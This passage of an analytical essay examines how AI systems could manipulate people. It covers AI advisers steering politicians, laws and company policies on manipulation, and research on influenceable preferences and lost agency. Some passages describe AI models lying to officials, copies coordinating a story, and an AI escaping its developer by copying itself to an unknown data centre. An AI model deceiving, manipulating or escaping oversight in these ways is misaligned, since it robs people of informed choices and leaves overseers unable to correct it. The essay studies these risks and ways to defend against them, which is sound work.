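The commenter also compares AIs with human technical advisers. These advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but this hasn't destroyed any democracies. The author replies that an AI would have far more reach because it would also act as an assistant, choosing and summarising what politicians read, and would do this for many of them at once. Human advisers have found it hard to influence so many people, and politicians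 have still done most of the important thinking. The author thinks developers would try to control what their models say but isn't confident that they would succeed well enough, especially if AIs turn out to be very hard to align.

The two end up closer than they began. The commenter had been imagining somewhat weaker AIs, and agrees that people would be strongly tempted to defer to more powerful ones on every question of strategy. But the commenter would call this deference to competent machines rather than persuasion. I think the distinction matters, because communicating with AIs only through short, dry reports could protect people from eloquence but would do little to stop them from obeying an adviser that is usually right.

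The essay suggests that developers and governments could stop copies of an AI from sharing large stores of memory across a government, which would make it harder for the copies to coordinate a story. Outside researchers could test whether models lie and publicise the results. Developers could retrain a model when an official catches it in a lie, reward it for confessing, or look for signs of deception inside it. Changing the model's objective so that manipulation doesn't help achieve it would be better, where possible. The author doubts that training for truthfulness would fix a model that had already learned to deceive despite its safety training.

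A company is also not a neutral judge of the commenter's examples. If it trains its model to give approved answers about whether AI is dangerous, users get the company's view of its own product, which may or may not be better than the model's view.

### Laws and company policies

The AI Act goes further than requiring labels. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems outright. Several conditions have to hold at once:

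- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to distort somebody's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers effects as well as objectives, so a company can't escape it just by denying that it wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. But it's arguable whether the word "purposefully" covers tactics that a model learned by itself. Many cases would also fail to meet the last two conditions. The chatbot that promoted e-books changed people's choices, but getting the wrong book isn't significant harm. It's also hard to prove what somebody would otherwise have decided, particularly if the AI told them nothing false. Fines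 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A separate EU code of practice, published in July 2025, covers the most capable general-purpose models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies have to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This includes distorting the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it is closer to the concerns about AI takeover than Article 5 is. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's own duties apply to companies either way.

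China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, target companion chatbots. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 prohibited providers from using emotional traps to get users to make unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

AI companies have set some limits for themselves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that says which abilities would require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. In November 2025, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the dangerous abilities that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It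 said it would deal with the problem through its usage rules instead, such as a ban on using its models for political campaigning.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest modelling future rules on the EU's regulation of political advertising, which makes advertisers name their sponsors. A chatbot working for a campaign would then have to disclose its purpose. They acknowledge that the disclosure depends on what the organisation running the chatbot reports, so they want it to be binding and open to audit. That could work well against a dishonest campaign, but it would not reveal the purpose of an AI that had deceived the organisation running it.

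Developers have a reason to obey the law because they can be fined. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would not have that reason, though it might still need people's help. The table compares the defences on both points.

| Defence | Does it bind a developer? | Would it still work against an AI that had escaped control but needed people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 5 and 50 | Yes, for AI systems offered or used in the EU | No, though authorities could still punish people who helped it |
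| EU code of practice | Only if the company signs | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Yes, for services offered in China | No |
| Company thresholds | Only as long as the company keeps its own policy | No |
| Warnings and training | Only where a law requires them | Partly, because people would remember some of what they had learned |
| A second AI | No | Only if it was honest and the first AI couldn't tamper with it |
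| Independent approvals and checks in person | Only where a law or contract requires them | Yes, for anything the AI couldn't do without the approvers |

The laws matter mostly before an AI escapes, when they can make a company look for manipulation and fix it. Procedures can keep working for longer, but only while the AI depends on people. A rule that two technicians must agree to keep a server running is an obstacle to an AI that can't run anywhere else. If the AI has already copied itself to a data centre that nobody knows about, the technicians can follow the rule and shut down the server without stopping the AI.

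## Can a far more capable AI avoid manipulating people at all?

Warnings, laws and approval rules are defences against an AI that is trying to steer people. A well-meaning AI would raise a different problem if it could foresee how people would react to everything it said. Suppose the technician asks such an AI whether she should leave her job and train as a nurse. It considers three replies, all of them truthful:

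| Reply | What the AI foresees |
| --- | --- |
| Begin with salaries and pensions | She stays in her job and is fairly content |
| Begin with what she has said about nursing her mother | She retrains and is glad she did |
| Decline to advise her | Her sister talks her out of it, and she regrets it at fifty |

The AI has to choose one of these futures for her. Declining to advise is one of the options, and tossing a coin between the other two would still be choosing to give each an even chance. A human friend would influence her too, but he doesn't know how his words will affect her, so he can say what he thinks and leave the decision to her.

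No AI has this kind of foresight now, but the problem doesn't require perfect forecasts. It grows gradually as they improve.

None of the three replies obviously bypasses her judgement. Human manipulators usually have to lie, apply pressure or hide something to get what they want, so people look for those signs. An AI that could predict everyone's reactions might never need to do any of these things.

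### Marks of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible marks of manipulation, and found difficulties with all four. An AI's foresight makes them worse.

Checking AIs for incentives to influence people would flag a good AI tutor, because its reward depends on what its pupil comes to believe. It could also miss a careless AI adviser that has no stake in a technician's career but lists the facts in whatever order is convenient, knowing that the order will determine her future.

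Intent is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, from Ashton, under which an AI intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. An AI that foresees everything would meet the foresight condition for every effect it has, and usually the conditions about alternatives and observation too. Only the benefit condition would then separate intended effects from unintended ones. If the AI's advice slowly left the technician unable to decide anything for herself, but the AI gained nothing from this, it would not have intended the result under this definition, even though it foresaw it.

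Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Nobody could fully understand how a far more capable AI chose its words, so even its plain and accurate medical diagnoses would be somewhat covert. Disclosure would not solve this problem. The AI could tell the technician that it had begun with salaries because this would make her stay, but it would also know how that admission would affect her.

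Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm by Richens and colleagues, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. By this definition, the reply about salaries didn't harm the technician, because she would have ended up worse off if the AI had said nothing. This would be true even if the AI had chosen that reply over the better one because her employer wanted to keep her. A kind lie wouldn't count as harm either, as long as it made her happier.

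Philosophers' definitions have a similar problem. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, as quoted by Carroll and colleagues, define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that works by "targeting and exploiting" people's "decision-making vulnerabilities". Under this definition, a message timed for the end of a tired technician's shift counts as manipulation. But an AI that waits until morning, when she thinks more clearly, exploits no weakness, even though it still chooses the time knowing what she will decide. According to the same paper, Noggle's survey of the literature includes accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure. The replies about nursing need not involve any of these. Like the prosecutor's honest test, they give her reasons she can weigh, but the AI has selected those reasons.

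A more useful test is whether the AI would have given the same reply if that reply had led to a different decision. A good doctor, for example, explains the risks of an operation whether or not the patient goes on to refuse it. An AI that passed this test would influence people without steering them. But the test is too strict as a general rule, because someone who chooses his words carefully to talk a drunk friend out of driving home would fail it. If steering is sometimes right, somebody has to decide which results an AI may aim for. The results the person wants are an obvious choice, but the AI can also change what the person wants.

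### Present, initial and final preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of decision-making, the Markov decision process, to cover this case. The standard model has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, and probabilities for how each action changes the state. A single reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) scores each step from state *s* to state *s*′ through action *a*.

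The extended model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they judge things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world:

P(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

The same step can therefore get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it. If no plan is best according to every version the person could become, the paper calls the problem "normatively ambiguous".

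In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. A day of conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a day without them turns him back. The scores are as follows:

| Who judges | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI plans for ten days. If it serves his present preferences, each day's score is the one he would give it at the time. Leaving him alone scores 10 a day, for a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every day scores −100 on the first day but 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The next table compares this with letting Bob's initial or final self judge all ten days.

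| Preferences the AI serves | Leaving him alone every day | Showing him conspiracy theories every day | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 100 | 800 | Converts him |
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 | Leaves him alone |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 | Converts him |

Over *n* days, the total for present preferences is 10*n* if the AI doesn't convert Bob and 100*n* − 200 if it does, so converting him gives the higher total once the AI plans for at least three days. If the AI serves his final preferences, converting him gives the higher total even over a single day, because the converted Bob judges that day. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

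Serving initial preferences seems right for Bob only because of where he started. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one, and would convert him back if he recovered. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he came to hate it.

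Concluding that the AI should convert Bob because 800 is better than 100 assumes that his two selves' scores are on the same scale. Each self would also have a reason to exaggerate. Natural Bob could prevent his conversion by scoring the first day below −800. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the exaggeration would never end.

The mathematics alone can't settle the matter either. The paper describes another AI with the same scores, a personal trainer that can nudge a woman named Diana to exercise. She is tired, scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want to be nudged, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but no rule based only on the scores can do both.

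The paper compares eight rules and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person rates its plan at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but the trainer would also have to leave Diana on the couch. Doing nothing also isn't always a neutral baseline, because if millions of people already consulted an AI every day, its sudden silence would change their lives.

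Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers will face a difficult trade-off. They can build an AI that acts only where its help is unambiguously good, which may mean it does very little, or they can make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable and risk getting them wrong. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

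### Values that fail in unfamiliar places

Even a person with stable preferences might give unreliable answers about them. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai asks how to prevent "aligned" AIs, which try to do what people want, from unintentionally corrupting human values. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples, like the picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon, and on inputs very different from their training data. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems.

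People developed their moral reactions by dealing with families, neighbours and strangers. Those reactions may be a poor guide to questions such as whether it is wrong to delete one of a thousand copies of the same mind. If someone sincerely asked an AI for help with such questions, it could respond with arguments that nobody had ever had to answer.

A search for what people would approve of most can also find the places where their approval is mistaken. Suppose that someone's approval of each option is its real value to her plus an error, that the two are independent, and that both follow bell curves. If the AI picks the option she would approve of most, then on average the share of its apparent advantage that is real is

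σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²)

where σᵥ is the standard deviation of the real values and σₑ that of the errors. On familiar matters, the errors might vary half as much as the values, and 80% of the advantage would be real. On unfamiliar ones they might vary three times as much, and only 10% would be. (These figures are invented.) Searching through more options would make the best one look better without raising that percentage.

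The comparison with classifiers is imperfect because it is less clear what would make someone's values mistaken than what would make the label on a picture of a panda wrong. One possible sign is that the person would change their mind after hearing a good reply or living with the result. It's also unclear what people should rely on when an argument and their instincts disagree. Instinct can stop them from committing an atrocity that an elegant theory seems to justify, but it has also made them cruel to outsiders, and reflection has sometimes corrected that. Dai's analogy is therefore plausible, but it doesn't establish how easily human values would fail.

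### Losing agency to a helpful AI

People might also lose control of their lives without feeling any loss. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* draws on a neuroscience theory that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what their brain predicted. That comparison helps them tell whether they or somebody else moved their arm, but not where their intentions came from. A person could pursue goals that an AI had gradually given her and still feel entirely free.

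An AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions can get better at doing so, or it can make their intentions easier to satisfy. A music service, for example, could learn a listener's varied tastes or narrow them to one predictable genre. The paper claims that AI systems will converge on simplifying people. That seems too strong, because simplifying people raises an AI's score only if the score depends on their later requests and the AI's earlier replies can change those requests.

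In the paper's simulations, AI could change people's goals drastically even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. A steady push can have this effect because random influences partly cancel out. Suppose other influences move a person's opinion 1 unit a day in a random direction, while an AI moves it 0.05 units a day, always in the same direction. After ten years, or 3,650 days, the random influences will typically have moved it about 60 units (the square root of 3,650) and the AI about 180.

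The paper's remedy is to make AIs protect people's agency as a separate goal. It measures agency by adding up the value of all the worthwhile goals a person could still pursue. If any of these goals has become worse, the paper multiplies its remaining value by a factor ζ to discourage an AI from sacrificing some goals for others.

This penalty fails when the AI makes a person's other goals impossible, which is the case where it matters most. Suppose the technician's job is worth 5 to her, nursing 4 and playing in a band 3, for a total of 12. The AI's advice raises the value of the job to 14 but makes the other two goals impossible. Her score becomes 14 + ζ × 0 + ζ × 0 = 14, whatever the value of ζ, so the AI appears to have improved her agency. Subtracting ζ times the value she lost would work better. The score would then be 14 − 7ζ, which is below 12 if ζ is more than about 0.29.

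Even a corrected formula would have trouble with losses that people choose. Someone who marries or trains as a surgeon gives up many other possible lives, and an AI that discouraged this would not be protecting her freedom. The paper also proposes that AIs take over more and more of the evaluation of agency, which would make people depend on an AI's judgement of how independent they were.

### Options that people can't understand

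Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers an AI whose options don't fit human concepts at all. No human can give an example of an option no human could think of, so Conitzer instead imagines people who sincerely serve ants. He assumes the technical problem of making these people obey has been solved, and tells the story through their fictional memoirs.

| What guides or limits the humans | What happens |
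| --- | --- |
| They get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies | They farm anteaters so that they can kill more of them |
| They may only give the ants information | They can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants |
| They may take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| They must do what the ants would want if they understood | A council debates the ants' wishes and decides to send some of them travelling at nearly the speed of light |

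These stories pose a problem for any definition of persuasion that requires people to inspect the reasons for a choice. An AI proposing an option that people could not understand would have to describe it more simply. Several descriptions might be equally fair but lead people to different decisions, so the AI would largely make the decision itself by choosing one.

Unlike ants, people can ask questions. They also already consent to surgery that they couldn't describe in detail, because they understand pain, risk and recovery. So people can consent to something without understanding how it is done, if they understand the result. It's much less clear what consent would mean if the result were as strange to people as near-light-speed travel is to ants. Conitzer considers whether people could learn to understand everything important, perhaps with an AI's help, but sees no good reason to be confident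 that they could. He points out that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

### Endorsement, limits and room for mistakes

One reply is that influence is legitimate if the person would endorse it with full information. This test works well when the only problem is a mistaken belief. If Bob would reject the conspiracy theories once he knew the evidence against them, the AI shouldn't convert him to them. The test doesn't settle Derek's case, because he could know that poetry would make him unhappy and still want to write it. The technician might also endorse different careers depending on the order in which she learned the facts. Conitzer doubts there is a meaningful answer to what ants would want if they understood physics, because they would have to be different creatures to understand it.

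A more practical version is to ask people before and after. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a website next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Requiring approval both times would protect Bob, because his natural self would refuse. It would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, unless she had agreed in advance while feeling energetic. But an AI that foresaw people's answers could choose when and how to ask.

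Another reply is to limit how far ahead the AI optimises. An AI that optimised only for the next moment would not be rewarded for converting Bob, since his first day of conspiracy theories scores −100. But a short horizon can also encourage bad influence. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses readers' trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon would use it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

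It may be better to limit which predictions the AI can use. When it answers the technician, it could use a forecast of whether she would understand each reply, but not of which career she would choose. It would still influence her, but it would no longer choose a reply because of the life it would lead to. This is the most promising answer to the problem of the three replies, although developers would have to make sure that the AI ignored what it knew. The limit would also rule out some useful help, because therapists and teachers often choose their words for the changes they expect those words to cause. It is also hard to separate helping someone understand from influencing what they decide. Calming a frightened patient helps him understand an operation and also makes him more likely to agree to it.

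The last reply is to leave people room to make bad decisions. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant could remind her once of her earlier request and then place the order. If it can foresee whether the reminder will work, it still influences the result. Leaving her room means accepting a decision it expects to be bad, rather than looking for words that would prevent it.

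This works for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, and that mainly affect themselves. Alice can eat better tomorrow, and the technician can apply to nursing school next year. It works badly for Conitzer's ants, because the fungus would kill them before they could learn from their mistake. A government might sensibly forbid an AI to steer people's meals or careers, but still want it to use the most effective honest argument it could find to stop a laboratory from releasing a deadly virus.
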